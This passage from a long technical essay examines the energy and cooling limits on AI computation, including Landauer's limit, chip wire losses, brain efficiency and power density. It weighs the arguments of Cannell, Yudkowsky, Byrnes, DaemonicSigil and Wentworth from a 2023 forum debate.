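| Earth in 2025 | 2 × 10¹³ | 2 × 10²⁵ | 2 × 10⁹ |
| Type I | 10¹⁶ | 10²⁸ | 10¹² |
| Type II | 3.8 × 10²⁶ | 3.8 × 10³⁸ | 3.8 × 10²² |
| Type III | 4 × 10³⁷ | 4 × 10⁴⁹ | 4 × 10³³ |

No civilisation would use all its power for computing, so Sharma also considers shares of 1%, 5% and 10%, assuming a population of ten billion. At 1%, today's Earth could run 20 million brain-equivalents, or one for every 500 people. A Type I civilisation could run one per person at 1% and ten per person at 10%.

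The brain-equivalents depend on the two assumed figures. Using Carlsmith's 10¹⁵ instead of 10¹⁶ would raise every number in the last column tenfold, and using the Rubin GPU's peak 8-bit rate would raise them another sevenfold. Sharma puts the combined uncertainty at 1.5 to 2 orders of magnitude in either direction, so "one AI per person" for a Type I civilisation could mean anything from one AI per hundred people to a hundred AIs per person. The ranking of the levels comes from the power figures alone, so it would be the same for any computer.

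Sharma's figure for Earth is also too high, because it assumes that chips could use all of the world's primary energy. With the 3.3 terawatts of electricity that people consume, and Sharma's other figures unchanged, Earth could support about 330 million brain-equivalents instead of two billion. Sharma also wrongly claims in the discussion section that Earth, with all its present energy devoted to computing, would have more computing power than a Type I civilisation that devoted 1% of its energy. In the paper's own tables, Earth would reach 2 × 10²⁵ operations per second, a fifth of the Type I civilisation's 10²⁶.

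Sharma's projection of training runs is more useful for this dispute because it doesn't involve the brain. A line fitted through twelve leading models from 2012 to 2026 shows the computation in the largest training runs growing about 3.5-fold a year. If this continued, a run in 2035 would take about 2.5 × 10³¹ operations. At 10¹² operations per joule, that run would use 7,000 terawatt-hours, a quarter of the electricity the world consumed in 2025. Sharma concludes that without large gains in efficiency, training would outgrow any reasonable energy budget by the mid-2030s. If the energy per run grew by a factor of 100 to 1,000 over those nine years, efficiency would have to improve roughly a hundredfold to provide the rest of the growth in computation.

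These are extrapolations, and Sharma warns that the slope is sensitive to the choice of models. Still, they support part of Cannell's worry. A supply far larger than one training run needs in 2026 could become a tight limit within a decade if runs keep growing and chips don't improve much.

### Who else needs the power

Computing gets a small share of the world's energy partly because other people are using the rest. Bloomberg's *Global 2025 Power Demand Rose as EV, Data Centers Grew, IEA Says* (2026) reports that electricity demand grew quickly in 2025, mainly because of industry, household appliances and commercial buildings. Cooling equipment alone uses about 3,000 terawatt-hours a year, six times as much as all datacentres. The IEA expects this to reach 4,900 terawatt-hours by 2035, according to Süddeutsche Zeitung's *Erstmals wird weltweit mehr gekühlt als geheizt* (2026). That increase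 is about four times what datacentres used in 2025. Electricity supplies only 23% of the energy that people and businesses use, and as cars and heating switch to it, they will compete with datacentres for the same power stations.

Competition of this kind doesn't set a fixed limit, because an AI company can outbid most other customers. In *Key Questions on Energy and AI*, the IEA (2026) puts the cost of an advanced AI datacentre, including its computers, at $40,000 to $50,000 per kilowatt. Supplying one kilowatt for a year costs about $900 at 10 cents per kilowatt-hour. An operator who has already paid for the hardware could therefore pay several times the usual price for power without adding much to the total cost. Households and aluminium smelters couldn't afford that, and a government would probably step in long before datacentres bought half the supply.

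At the scale of the whole world, computers are much scarcer than energy. Based on the same cost figure, building enough datacentres to draw all 3.3 terawatts of the world's electricity would cost between $130 trillion and $165 trillion, more than the world economy produces in a year. Investment in datacentres was $565 billion in 2025, according to Asianet Newsable. At that pace, construction would take more than 200 years, and operators would have to replace the chips many times. Investment is rising fast, so this is not a forecast.

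Locally, the reverse can be true. Developers in Northern Virginia, Texas, Denmark and Finland have planned far more datacentre capacity than their grids can currently support, and the IEA expects they won't build all of it. The world's 3.3 terawatts are spread over thousands of separate networks and customers, and spare power in one country is of little use to a datacentre in another without lines to carry it.

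## How much computation a joule can buy

Building more power stations would provide more computation, and so would raising η, the number of operations per joule. Yudkowsky and Cannell disagreed about how much η could rise. Yudkowsky thought the brain used about half a million times the minimum energy for its computation, while Cannell thought it came within a factor of about ten. Both figures are defensible because the two men used different minimums.

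### The Landauer limit

A computer stores a bit in something physical that can be in either of two states, such as a tiny capacitor that is charged or empty. Erasing the bit means putting it in one fixed state, say 0, whatever it held before. If 0 and 1 were equally likely beforehand, the bit had an entropy of k ln 2, where k is Boltzmann's constant, 1.38 × 10⁻²³ joules per kelvin. Afterwards only one state is possible, so its entropy is zero. By the second law of thermodynamics total entropy can't fall, so the surroundings must gain at least the k ln 2 that the bit lost. Surroundings at temperature T gain entropy Q/T when they absorb heat Q, and therefore

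Q ≥ kT ln 2

The Landauer limit, which the physicist Rolf Landauer published in 1961, is the minimum energy needed to erase one bit of information. At 300 kelvin, the temperature of a warm room, it is 2.9 × 10⁻²¹ joules, so one joule can erase at most 3.5 × 10²⁰ bits. Energies this small are easier to compare in electronvolts (eV). One electronvolt is the energy an electron gains when it crosses a difference of one volt, or 1.6 × 10⁻¹⁹ joules, so the limit is about 0.018 eV.

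*Landauer's Principle* (2016), a page of notes, calls the result "somewhat disputed", but nobody in the exchange about the brain disputed it, and it has experimental support. *Wiping data will cost you energy* (Johnston, 2012) reports the first measurement of the heat from a single erasure. The physicists used a laser to hold a tiny bead in one of two neighbouring wells and tracked it as it flipped between them.

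The minimum energy needed to erase a bit is lower at lower temperatures, but refrigeration cancels the saving. Pumping heat from a computer at 3 kelvin into a room at 300 kelvin takes at least 99 joules of work per joule of heat, which uses up the hundredfold saving on each erasure.

Chips are far from this limit. If a machine multiplies two 8-bit numbers and then erases only those numbers, it erases 16 bits, which takes a minimum of just under 0.3 eV. A joule would then be enough for about 2 × 10¹⁹ multiplications. The Rubin GPU performs 7 × 10¹² operations per joule at its peak 8-bit rate, so it uses about three million times the minimum energy.

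### What a reliable switch costs

A transistor that worked at the Landauer limit would make too many errors to be useful. A transistor holds a bit behind an energy barrier, and thermal motion sometimes carries an electron over it. The chance of this is roughly e^(−E/kT), where E is the height of the barrier and kT is 0.026 eV at room temperature.

| Height of barrier | Chance of an error |
|---|---|
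| 0.018 eV (Landauer limit) | 50% |
| 0.1 eV | 2% |
| 0.5 eV | 4 × 10⁻⁹ |
| 1 eV | 2 × 10⁻¹⁷ |
| 1.5 eV | 6 × 10⁻²⁶ |

*Brain Efficiency* gives similar values at low energies, 49% at 0.02 eV and 1% at 0.1 eV, and puts the energy needed for high reliability at 1 eV.

Chips need error rates as low as those in the last rows. *Limits to the Energy Efficiency of CMOS Microprocessors* (Ho, Erdil and Besiroglu, 2023) studies CMOS, the standard technology for digital chips. One of its examples is Nvidia's H100, which has 80 billion transistors and runs at 1.83 billion cycles a second. If a tenth of the transistors switch in each cycle, which is typical, the chip makes 1.5 × 10¹⁹ switches a second. The formula then gives a couple of hundred errors a second with barriers of 1 eV, and about one every two weeks with barriers of 1.5 eV. Cannell expected only about two errors a month from a GPU at 1 eV,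 which looks optimistic, but achieving that rate requires raising the barrier by only half an electronvolt.

An ordinary chip turns all of this energy into heat whenever the bit changes, because the charge drains to ground. Cannell therefore estimated that a reliable switch needs at least about 50 times the Landauer limit in practice.

The forum member DaemonicSigil objected to this step in *The Brain is Not Close to Thermodynamic Limits on Computation*, a 2023 reply to Cannell. A reliable bit needs a high barrier, but a machine can recover and reuse most of the barrier's energy. Only kT ln 2 has to become heat, no matter how reliable the bit is.

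A short calculation supports this. Both states start at the same energy, and the machine slowly raises the energy of state 1. Thermal motion keeps moving the bit back and forth, and when state 1 is higher by E, the bit is in it with probability 1/(1 + e^(E/kT)). Raising state 1 takes work only while the bit is in it. As E rises from zero to a very high value, the work adds up to kT ln 2, and by then the bit is almost certainly in state 0. The machine can then put up a barrier between the states and lower state 1 again with almost no work.

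In a second post, *time and energy costs to erase a bit*, DaemonicSigil calculated the energy needed for erasure. Cannell replied that the calculation gave an average over many bits, not the energy needed to reliably erase one particular bit at one particular time. DaemonicSigil was right about the thermodynamics, because the average determines the heat, and every erasure takes close to the average energy if the machine raises the level slowly enough. But a transistor switches in about 100 picoseconds and dissipates its energy in the process, so Cannell was right about the chips people can buy.

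### Wires

Much of a chip's energy goes into its wires rather than its transistors. Ho and colleagues think wires probably account for most of it now, because transistors have shrunk while the total length of wire on a chip has grown.

Cannell models a wire as a row of tiles, each about 1 nanometre long, which is roughly the wavelength of an electron with 1 eV of energy. Each tile uses the energy needed to hold one bit against thermal noise and pass it to the next tile. At 1 eV per tile, a millimetre of wire uses 1.6 × 10⁻¹³ joules per bit, which he rounds to 100 femtojoules (a femtojoule is 10⁻¹⁵ joules). At a tenth of a volt, with elaborate error correction, he gets about 10 femtojoules. Real wires on chips use roughly 10 to 100 femtojoules per bit per millimetre, and Cannell saw this match as strong evidence for the model.

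Steven Byrnes, a physicist, rejected the model in *My side of an argument with Jacob Cannell about chip interconnect losses* (2023). When a signal takes a tenth of a nanosecond to rise on a wire a tenth of a millimetre long, the voltage rises almost simultaneously along the whole wire. Neighbouring pieces of the wire never hold different bits, so no piece has to erase its own bit to copy its neighbour's. The energy goes into charging the wire, which acts as a capacitor. The energy needed is ½CV², where C is the capacitance and V the voltage.

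Ho and colleagues give a capacitance of about 2 picofarads per centimetre for wires on present chips. With that value, the capacitor formula gives 100 femtojoules per millimetre at 1 volt, the same as Cannell's figure. At a tenth of a volt it gives 1 femtojoule, compared with Cannell's 10, because energy in this formula falls with the square of the voltage. So the match at 1 volt doesn't support the tile model, and lowering the voltage saves more energy than Cannell allowed.

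Chips use high voltages because a normal transistor needs about 500 millivolts to switch reliably. Byrnes calculates that a signal of 0.7 millivolts would already be well above the electrical noise in the wire. Designers use the same voltage for wires and transistors, so the wires run at about 700 times the voltage they need and use about 500,000 times the energy. Avoiding this would take either a tiny voltage converter at every transistor or a new kind of switch that works at about a millivolt. Byrnes lists several candidates, including miniature mechanical relays and stacks of crystals that change shape under a voltage. Some exist as laboratory demonstrations, but he doubts they will be in commercial chips soon.

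Another participant, spxtr, checked Cannell's floor against an ordinary coaxial cable. A 100-metre cable carrying a 1-watt signal loses about 0.9 watts as heat. In theory it could carry 160 billion bits a second, so it would use about 0.05 femtojoules per bit per millimetre, some 200 times less than Cannell's lower figure. This shows that Cannell's floor is not a general physical limit, but it could still hold for chips, since such a cable is far too thick to use in one.

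A commenter on Byrnes's post traced the tiles to papers by the engineers Ralph Cavin and Victor Zhirnov. Cavin and Zhirnov used the tiles to estimate the energy needed to copy one switch's output to about four others in a chip packed as tightly as possible. For long wires, they used the same capacitor formula as Byrnes. Cannell replied that his use of "fundamental" had been "regrettable", and that he had meant a trade-off in which a wire can use less energy per bit if it takes up more space or works more slowly. This claim is much weaker, but it fits both the coaxial cable and the chip.

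### The cost of fetching a brain's memory

*Brain Efficiency* uses the wire energy to estimate what a GPU would spend on imitating a brain. The synapses hold about 10¹⁵ bits. The memory of a large GPU is about 3 centimetres, or 3 × 10⁷ nanometres, from the circuits that do the arithmetic. At 10⁻¹⁹ joules per bit per nanometre, reading every connection once costs

10¹⁵ × 10⁻¹⁹ × 3 × 10⁷ = 3,000 joules

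Doing this 100 times a second takes 300 kilowatts, while the brain runs on 10 or 20 watts. The brain avoids this energy use because each synapse stores its own strength and does its own multiplication. Only the outputs of nerve cells have to travel far, and there are about 10,000 connections for every output.

The energy figure is realistic, even though the tile model is probably wrong. Cannell's numbers imply 3 picojoules per bit (a picojoule is 1,000 femtojoules), while Ho and colleagues list about 5 for reading a bit from a GPU's main memory. Signal Integrity Journal also gives about 5 picojoules for sending a bit across a circuit board at high speed. But about 90% of that is lost in the chips' input and output circuits and hardly any in the wire, so shortening the wire would save less energy than Cannell's calculation suggests.

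A 16-bit arithmetic operation takes about 150 femtojoules, while fetching one 16-bit number from memory takes about 80,000. A chip therefore has to use each number it fetches about 500 times before the arithmetic uses as much energy as the fetching.

This is why the 300 kilowatts applies only to running one copy of the network at a time. Cannell estimates that about 1,000 GPUs could hold the whole network in memory and run 1,000 copies of it at once. If the copies run in step, the chips can fetch each connection strength once and use it for all of them, which reduces the power needed for fetching to 300 watts per copy. Each copy still has to move its own signals, so the true figure is higher. The example is a good argument against running a single artificial brain on GPUs, but a much weaker one against running many.

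### Synapses

Cannell's estimate for the brain also depends on the minimum energy a synapse uses per operation. In his model, a synapse multiplies an incoming signal by a stored strength and represents the result as a number of ions. Because the ions move randomly, a count of N fluctuates by about √N. Distinguishing 256 levels, the precision of an 8-bit number, therefore takes about 256², or 65,000, ions. Cannell uses about 100,000, which comes to roughly 6,000 eV, or 10⁻¹⁵ joules, per multiplication.

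The synapses would need at least 0.1 to 1 watt to perform 10¹⁴ to 10¹⁵ multiplications a second. The brain's wiring, about a billion metres in total, would need about another watt at 10 bits a second. Cannell estimates that the brain actually uses 10 watts, so he concludes that it uses at most ten times the power it needs.

DaemonicSigil answered that nothing in physics requires a multiplier to be analog, and that a digital one could in principle multiply two 8-bit numbers for less than 0.32 eV, almost 20,000 times less than Cannell's 6,000 eV for a synapse. Cannell called this nonsense because it ignored how real multipliers work. Estimates from Ho and colleagues can be used to check. A 4-bit multiplier needs about 300 transistors, of which about 30 switch per operation, and an 8-bit one would need about four times as many. At 1 eV each, 120 switches use 120 eV. With the shortest wires Ho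 and colleagues consider possible, 12.5 nanometres per transistor, the energy Cannell assigns to each tile of wire adds 1,500 eV. The total is about a quarter of his figure for a synapse, so the synapse compares reasonably well with a digital multiplier under his assumptions. Without the tile energy, the synapse uses about 50 times as much energy as the multiplier.

Yudkowsky wasn't persuaded either. In the comments on *$250 prize for checking Jake Cannell’s Brain Efficiency* (2023), he asked how the brain could be within even three orders of magnitude of maximum efficiency when a synapse releases about 10,000 molecules to pass on one signal and then pumps them all back. Cannell replied that a synapse does much more than pass on a bit, since it reads a stored strength, multiplies by it and updates it. Yudkowsky answered that this didn't explain why the job needed 10,000 molecules. The calculation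 with the crowd of ions explains this number only if the brain has to do arithmetic by counting particles.

### The prize and the two minimums

Alexander Gietelink Oldenziel had offered the prize because Cannell's analysis impressed him and he couldn't judge whether it was correct. More than 100 comments followed. In July 2023 he announced the result in *Brain Efficiency Cannell Prize Contest Award Ceremony*. Erdil, DaemonicSigil and Byrnes each won $150, and Cannell put up part of the money.

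All three winners had disputed Cannell's physics, but Gietelink Oldenziel awarded the prizes for new and substantial technical arguments, without ruling on who was right. He described himself as a layman. He had been strongly sympathetic to Cannell but became much more skeptical, and wrote that the tile model "seems likely invalid". He still thought many of Cannell's points about the trade-offs in designing brains and computers were sensible. The objections to the tile model rest on standard electronics and seem sound when checked against the capacitor formula, though the contest was not a peer review.

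Cannell mainly defended his claim by saying he had only meant conventional, irreversible computers, which erase bits as they work and lose the energy that held them. When a participant said Cannell often left this condition out, Cannell agreed he should be more careful to write "limits for conventional computation".

Cannell's factor of ten compares the brain with machines that use reliable switches, lossy wires and analog synapses. With that condition included, his figure is compatible with Yudkowsky's half a million. At just under 0.3 eV each, 10¹⁴ to 10¹⁵ multiplications a second would take 5 to 50 millionths of a watt. The brain's 20 watts is 400,000 to 4 million times as much, a range that includes Yudkowsky's figure.

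Critics replied that the narrower claim couldn't support Cannell's conclusions about AI, since a superintelligence might build an unconventional computer. Cannell compared his position to calculating that an upcoming nuclear test won't set the atmosphere on fire, which doesn't require showing that no future technology ever could. The comparison is a fair answer to Yudkowsky's forecast, but not to Habryka's question of what an AI could eventually become.

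Byrnes didn't think the brain's efficiency mattered much. A computer that matched a person but used 1,000 times a brain's power would draw 20 kilowatts, which would cost about $2 an hour at 10 cents per kilowatt-hour.

### What is left in ordinary chips

Ho and colleagues made the most careful estimate of how much better conventional chips can get. They add the energy for switching transistors to the energy for charging wires, and give each quantity a range:

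| Quantity | Range at the limit |
|---|---|
| Energy per transistor switch | 3 × 10⁻²⁰ to 10⁻¹⁸ J (0.2 to 6 eV) |
| Transistors switched per 4-bit operation | 30 to 3,000 |
| Capacitance of wire | 0.2 to 2 pF per cm |
| Length of wire per transistor | 12.5 to 190 nm |
| Supply voltage | 0.1 to 0.6 V |

They then drew values at random from these ranges many times. The central result is 4.7 × 10¹⁵ 4-bit operations per joule. A multiplier's energy grows roughly with the square of the number of bits, so this corresponds to 2.9 × 10¹⁴ 16-bit operations per joule. The H100 performs 1.4 × 10¹², so a 207-fold improvement is possible, or 2.3 orders of magnitude. The standard deviation is 0.7 orders of magnitude, a factor of five, so the possible improvement could easily be as little as 40-fold or as much as 1,000-fold.

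The estimate is optimistic in one respect, because it mainly considers the wires inside the arithmetic unit and leaves out moving data over the longer distances to and from memory. But it is also conservative, because it excludes analog chips, reversible chips, optical links and chips that compute inside their memory.

Erdil co-wrote this estimate and was one of the critics who won the prize, yet the result is close to Cannell's, which put GPUs one to two orders of magnitude from their practical limit. The long argument about the physics of wires therefore changed the forecast for ordinary chips much less than readers might expect from its tone.

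### The trend up to 2026

Computers doubled their operations per joule about every 1.5 years between 1946 and 2000, and about every 2.7 years after that. Ho and colleagues cite the same 2.7-year doubling time for GPUs doing 32-bit arithmetic in the 15 years to 2023.

The ratings of two accelerators give a rough idea of the pace since then. The H100 came out in 2022 and Rubin about four years later. If the rest of the site adds as much to an H100's power as SemiAnalysis reports for the B300, each H100 accounts for about 1,100 watts and performs 9 × 10¹¹ 16-bit operations per joule. Rubin performs 1.6 × 10¹², less than twice as many. At the older pace, the number would have grown by a factor of 2.8 in four years.

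Other comparisons show much larger efficiency gains. With 8-bit numbers, Rubin gets almost three times as many operations per joule as the B300, which is one generation older. Rubin's 4-bit training rate per joule is about 15 times the H100's 16-bit rate, but most of that gain comes from using shorter numbers. Manufacturers can't keep shortening numbers for long, because a number needs at least one bit. All of these figures are peak ratings, and two chips are weak evidence for a trend.

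The central estimate of the limit, converted to 8-bit numbers, is about 170 times Rubin's efficiency. If efficiency doubles every 2.7 years, chips would reach the limit around 2046, give or take six years for the uncertainty in the limit. Sharma's projection for the largest training runs requires a hundredfold gain by 2035, or a doubling every 16 months.

### Reversible and superconducting computers

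The Landauer limit applies only to erasing bits, and a computer doesn't have to erase many. An AND gate takes in two bits and puts out one, so it loses information. A reversible gate puts out as many bits as it takes in, and a later step can always recover the inputs from the outputs. A machine built from such gates can compute an answer, copy it, and run backwards to clear its working memory without erasing anything. *Beyond Number of Bit Erasures* traces this line of research to Charles Bennett's work in 1973. Theorists then spent decades studying the trade-off between the extra steps and extra memory that reversible programs need.

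The hardware also has to recover the energy in its wires and transistors, which it can do by changing voltages gradually. The energy lost per operation is then inversely proportional to the time the operation takes. A chip running at a tenth of the speed loses a tenth as much energy per operation, so reversible computing could do the same work with a tenth of the power by using ten times as many chips.

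At recent prices, that would cost far more than it saved. Ho and colleagues estimate that an H100 cost $30,000 in 2023 and would use about $3,000 of electricity over five years. Buying nine more chips for $270,000 would save about $2,700 on electricity. The trade would make sense only for a civilisation that could make chips very cheaply and was already using most of its energy.

Cannell also pointed out that errors build up in a reversible machine until something corrects them, which takes energy, whereas ordinary chips erase noise at every step. He wrote in 2023 that the field of reversible computing was roughly one researcher, Michael Frank, and some graduate students. That summary was dismissive, and Cannell had a stake in the argument, but all commercial chips still work irreversibly.

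Superconducting wires carry current without resistance, so they could eliminate much of the energy used to move data. DaemonicSigil pointed out that some materials superconduct at the temperature of liquid nitrogen, 77 kelvin, where an ideal refrigerator uses about 3 joules to remove each joule of heat. Most superconducting logic circuits built so far need about 4 kelvin, where the minimum is 74 joules and real refrigerators use several times more. To save energy overall, these circuits must use several hundred times less energy than ordinary chips for the same computation.

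### The gain from the same power supply

With 8-bit operations as the common unit, the possibilities compare as follows:

| Kind of computer | Operations per joule | Gain over Rubin | Orders of magnitude |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rubin, whole site, peak | 7 × 10¹² | 1 | 0 |
| Conventional chips at their estimated limit | 1.2 × 10¹⁵ | 170 | 2.2 |
| Reliable 1 eV switches, wires free | 5 × 10¹⁶ | 7,000 | 3.9 |
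| Only the inputs erased, at the Landauer limit | 2 × 10¹⁹ | 3 million | 6.5 |

A reversible computer has no fixed ceiling on this scale, since it can always use less energy by running more slowly.

Only the second row describes something manufacturers could reach by improving what they already make, and estimates of it range from about 1.5 to 3 orders of magnitude. By chance, the central estimate matches the ratio of the world's total electricity supply to the power AI-focused datacentres use now. Better conventional chips could therefore increase AI's computation about as much as giving it all the world's electricity would.

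That improvement reverses the result of Cannell's comparison of the world's power supply with all living brains. On Carlsmith's middle estimate, the world's electricity would support almost 70 times the computation of all human brains, instead of 40% of it.

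## Power density: removing heat from chips, racks and datacentres

A chip turns every joule it uses into heat, however many operations it gets from that joule. If nothing carries the heat away, the chip gets hotter until it fails. Cannell advised studying cooling in the forum thread but gave no figures there, while *Brain Efficiency* contains a version of the argument with numbers.

### Volume and surface

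The argument starts from geometry. Suppose a solid cube of computing hardware has sides of length L and releases p watts in each cubic centimetre. It produces pL³ watts, all of which must leave through a surface of 6L². The heat passing through each square centimetre is therefore

pL³ / 6L² = pL / 6

If a cube generates p watts of heat per cubic centimetre, doubling its width doubles the heat that must leave through each square centimetre of its surface. If the best available cooling removes q watts per square centimetre, the cube can't be wider than L = 6q/p centimetres.

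For chips, this width is tiny. *Limits to Binary Logic Switch Scaling* (Zhirnov, Cavin and colleagues, 2003) cites an estimate that flowing coolant can remove at most about 1,000 watts per square centimetre from silicon. A busy AI chip releases roughly 100. A solid block of such chips, each ground down to a twentieth of a millimetre thick, would release 20,000 watts per cubic centimetre, so it could be at most 3 millimetres wide. It would contain about 5 square centimetres of silicon and use 540 watts, less than half the power of a single B300 accelerator.

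A brain releases about 0.017 watts per cubic centimetre, a million times less than the block. This low power density lets a brain be a solid lump, whereas a fast processor has to be flat to shed its heat.

### A brain without blood

*Brain Efficiency* asks how hot a brain would get if it could lose heat only by radiation. Every warm object radiates, and the Stefan–Boltzmann law gives the most it can radiate per square metre at temperature T:

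M = σT⁴, so T = (M/σ)^(1/4)

Here M is in watts per square metre, T is in kelvin and σ is 5.67 × 10⁻⁸. Cannell's figure for the brain, 1,000 watts per square metre, is about what direct sunlight delivers to the ground. At that power density, the law gives a temperature of 364 kelvin, or 91 °C.

Shrinking the brain to a tenth of its radius at the same power leaves it with a hundredth of the surface, so the power density rises a hundredfold. The temperature rises by the fourth root of 100, about 3.2. The same formula also works for chips:

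| Object | Watts per square metre | Temperature from radiation alone |
|---|---|---|
| Brain, with Cannell's figure | 10³ | 364 K |
| Brain shrunk tenfold in radius | 10⁵ | 1,150 K |
| GPU of 2021 | 10⁶ | 2,050 K |
| Brain shrunk a hundredfold in radius | 10⁷ | 3,640 K |

Cannell writes that even the unshrunk brain would get hot enough to boil its blood, though his own figure is slightly below boiling point. At the more realistic 180 watts per square metre, the brain would be at about −35 °C in empty space. In a room at 27 °C, where the walls radiate heat back, it would be at about 53 °C, which is still hot enough to kill a person.

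The GPU row is a bigger problem for the argument. Silicon would be liquid at 2,050 kelvin, yet heatsinks and fans kept GPUs of 2021 running for years. Cannell later explained that he had used the formula only to show how hot a computing element would get without flowing coolant, as in a vacuum. So the temperatures in the table indicate how much cooling a machine needs, but they don't show that providing it would be difficult.

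### Whether a smaller machine runs hotter

John Wentworth, an AI alignment researcher, argued that Cannell's section on temperature "basically just fails". Brains and chips lose heat by conduction to cooler material touching them, such as blood or a heatsink, so Wentworth replaced the radiation law with the law of conduction. He also pointed out that, in Cannell's own model, a smaller machine uses less power because its wires are shorter.

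His calculation takes a machine of radius R at temperature T, with surroundings at T₀. If wires use nearly all the power, and each millimetre of wire uses energy in proportion to temperature as in the Landauer limit, total power is proportional to T × R. Dividing by the surface area, which is proportional to R², gives the heat each unit of surface must pass:

heat produced per unit of area ∝ T/R

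Conduction carries heat in proportion to the temperature difference divided by the thickness of the layer it crosses. If that layer shrinks along with everything else,

heat removed per unit of area ∝ (T − T₀)/R

Halving the machine's radius halves its power and quarters its surface, so each unit of surface must shed twice as much heat. The conducting layer also becomes half as thick, so it conducts twice as much heat per unit of surface for the same temperature difference. These effects cancel, and the machine settles at the same temperature whatever its size. Wentworth concluded that shrinking is "plausibly free", though he said he was least confident about the thinner layer.

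Cannell replied that shrinking a brain reduces the energy used by its wires but not by its synapses, because each synapse still has to do the same multiplication. He estimates that the wires need about 1 watt and the synapses between 0.1 and 1 watt. Shrinking the radius tenfold would therefore raise the heat per unit of surface by a factor of 18 to 55, rather than the factor of ten that Wentworth's model implies. Wentworth's result fails for a brain as Cannell describes it, even if the conducting layer gets thinner.

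Cannell's other objection was that each drop of coolant can absorb only so much heat before it is as hot as the machine, and has to enter and leave through the machine's outer surface. If the coolant flows at a fixed speed, halving the machine's radius cuts the flow to a quarter but cuts the heat it produces by half at most. This scaling is correct, even for a machine full of cooling channels, but it doesn't show that the flow is anywhere near its maximum.

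If water enters a 10-centimetre cube, about the volume of a brain, through half of one face at 1 metre per second, 5 litres flow through it each second. If that water warms by 10 °C, it carries off roughly 200 kilowatts, ten thousand times what a brain uses. Under the same conditions, a 1-centimetre cube could lose 2 kilowatts and a 1-millimetre cube 20 watts, which is the power of the whole brain. The 1-millimetre figure is optimistic, because pumping water through such fine channels would take high pressure and the heat would still have to reach the water. But cooling wouldn't stop an engineer from making a brain ten times narrower, and *Brain Efficiency* itself estimates the room for shrinking at between ten and a hundred times.

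Cannell conceded that the brain is nowhere near the technological limits of active cooling, but argued that a body with 20 watts for its brain can't use much power for pumping. Wentworth answered that this constrains heads and has little to do with the hardware an AI might design. He also suggested cooling a machine with liquid nitrogen, which would provide a temperature difference about a hundred times the brain's maximum of 2.5 °C. That would work, but the earlier figures for refrigeration imply that it takes at least 3 joules of work to remove each joule of heat.

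Wentworth made the stronger argument in this exchange where AI is concerned, although his formula is flawed. By the end, Cannell said that the scaling of temperature with size was not one of his core claims.

Power density matters more for speed. Cannell imagines a neuromorphic computer that matches a brain and uses 10 watts at the brain's top rate of about 1,000 cycles a second. It would use 10 kilowatts at a million cycles a second and 10 megawatts at a billion. The 10-centimetre cube with water channels could easily remove 10 kilowatts of heat, but 10 megawatts would need fifty times as much cooling as the cube can provide. The hardware would therefore have to spread over at least 50 litres, with longer wires. Ten megawatts is still only 1% of the output of a large power station.

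### The densest possible array of switches

Zhirnov and colleagues asked what would happen if engineers could pack switches as tightly as quantum mechanics allows. Their switch is an electron in one of two wells with an energy barrier between them. They start with the smallest barrier that could work at all, the Landauer limit of 2.9 × 10⁻²¹ joules at room temperature, and use Heisenberg's uncertainty relations to find the smallest size and the shortest switching time:

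- The size is ħ/√(2mE), where ħ is the reduced Planck constant, m the mass of an electron and E the barrier energy. This comes to about 1.5 nanometres, so a square centimetre could hold 4.7 × 10¹³ switches.
- The switching time is ħ/E, about 0.04 picoseconds, or 27 trillion switches a second.

Multiplying the number of switches by the energy and the rate gives almost 4 million watts per square centimetre. Electrons can also tunnel through a barrier this thin, which raises the energy needed, and the paper's final range is 5 to 10 million watts per square centimetre. A light bulb filament releases about 100 watts per square centimetre, and the surface of the Sun about 6,000.

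At 1,000 watts per square centimetre, cooling could handle between a five-thousandth and a ten-thousandth of that heat. A designer could run a tiny fraction of the switches at full speed, or all of them several thousand times more slowly, or something in between. The general rule is

n × f × E ≤ q

where n is the number of switches per square centimetre, f is how often each one switches per second, E is the energy per switch and q is the heat that cooling can remove. For a given q and E, more switches mean slower switches. Zhirnov and colleagues concluded in 2003 that the industry was approaching this trade-off after thirty years in which chips had become both denser and faster.

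The rule is less restrictive than the figure of 10 million watts suggests, because the limit it sets on n × f, the total switching per square centimetre, is q/E, which rises as energy efficiency improves. An H100 uses about 700 watts on a chip of 8 square centimetres, or 86 watts per square centimetre. With cooling that could remove 1,000 watts per square centimetre, the same area could do about twelve times as much computation. Ho and colleagues estimate that conventional chips could become about 200 times more energy efficient. Together, these improvements would allow more than two thousand times the present computation per square centimetre.

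The industry's 2001 roadmap projected that chips would reach 93 watts per square centimetre in 2016 and, according to the paper, listed no known way to cool them. The H100 now runs at about that power density in thousands of datacentre halls. Researchers had already removed 790 watts per square centimetre in a laboratory in 1981, by running water through fine channels cut into the silicon. The difficulty was mostly making such cooling cheap and reliable.

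The array's switches are also irreversible and lose their whole barrier energy each time they switch. Lent, Liu and Lu (2006), in *Bennett clocking of quantum dot cellular automata*, tested claims about such limits against a different design, in which the arrangement of electrons in a cell represents a bit. They calculated that clocking the cells so that the circuit can undo its intermediate steps makes the loss very low without making the circuit more complex. Nobody sells such computers, but the design shows that the figure of 5 to 10 million watts applies to one way of computing.

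### Why part of a chip stays idle

For about thirty years, manufacturers could double the number of transistors in an area without increasing its heat. The engineer Robert Dennard explained why in 1974. The power of a switching transistor is proportional to CV²f, where C is its capacitance, V the voltage and f the frequency. Making every part 30% smaller cuts C and V by 30% each and lets f rise by 40%:

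0.7 × 0.7² × 1.4 ≈ 0.5

Each transistor then uses half as much power, and twice as many fit in the same area, so the power density stays the same.

This ended around 2004, because transistors leak current and switch unreliably when the voltage gets too low. With V fixed, the product is 0.7 × 1.4, or about 1, so each transistor uses as much power as before and the heat per square centimetre doubles with every generation. After three generations, a chip that used all its transistors at full speed would release eight times the original heat. If cooling hasn't improved, only an eighth of them can run at full speed at once.

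Intel abruptly cancelled a 4-gigahertz processor in 2004 because its power density would have required awkward cooling, according to Markov's 2014 review, *Limits on fundamental limits to computation*. Processor makers then kept clock speeds roughly constant and added more cores. Markov also reported a forecast that 99% of a chip would soon have to stay unused. Engineers call the unused part dark silicon.

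Chip designers can lower power density by filling much of the chip's area with memory, which produces little heat, or by running the logic at a lower voltage and speed. An H100 runs at 1.83 gigahertz, about half the speed of an ordinary desktop processor. Slower circuits at a lower voltage also do more operations per joule, and Markov cites a possible hundredfold saving for circuits that operate near the lowest voltage at which transistors switch. However, they need more silicon for the same output. With a fixed power supply, a designer who accepts lower density can therefore get more computation in total.

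### Stacking chips

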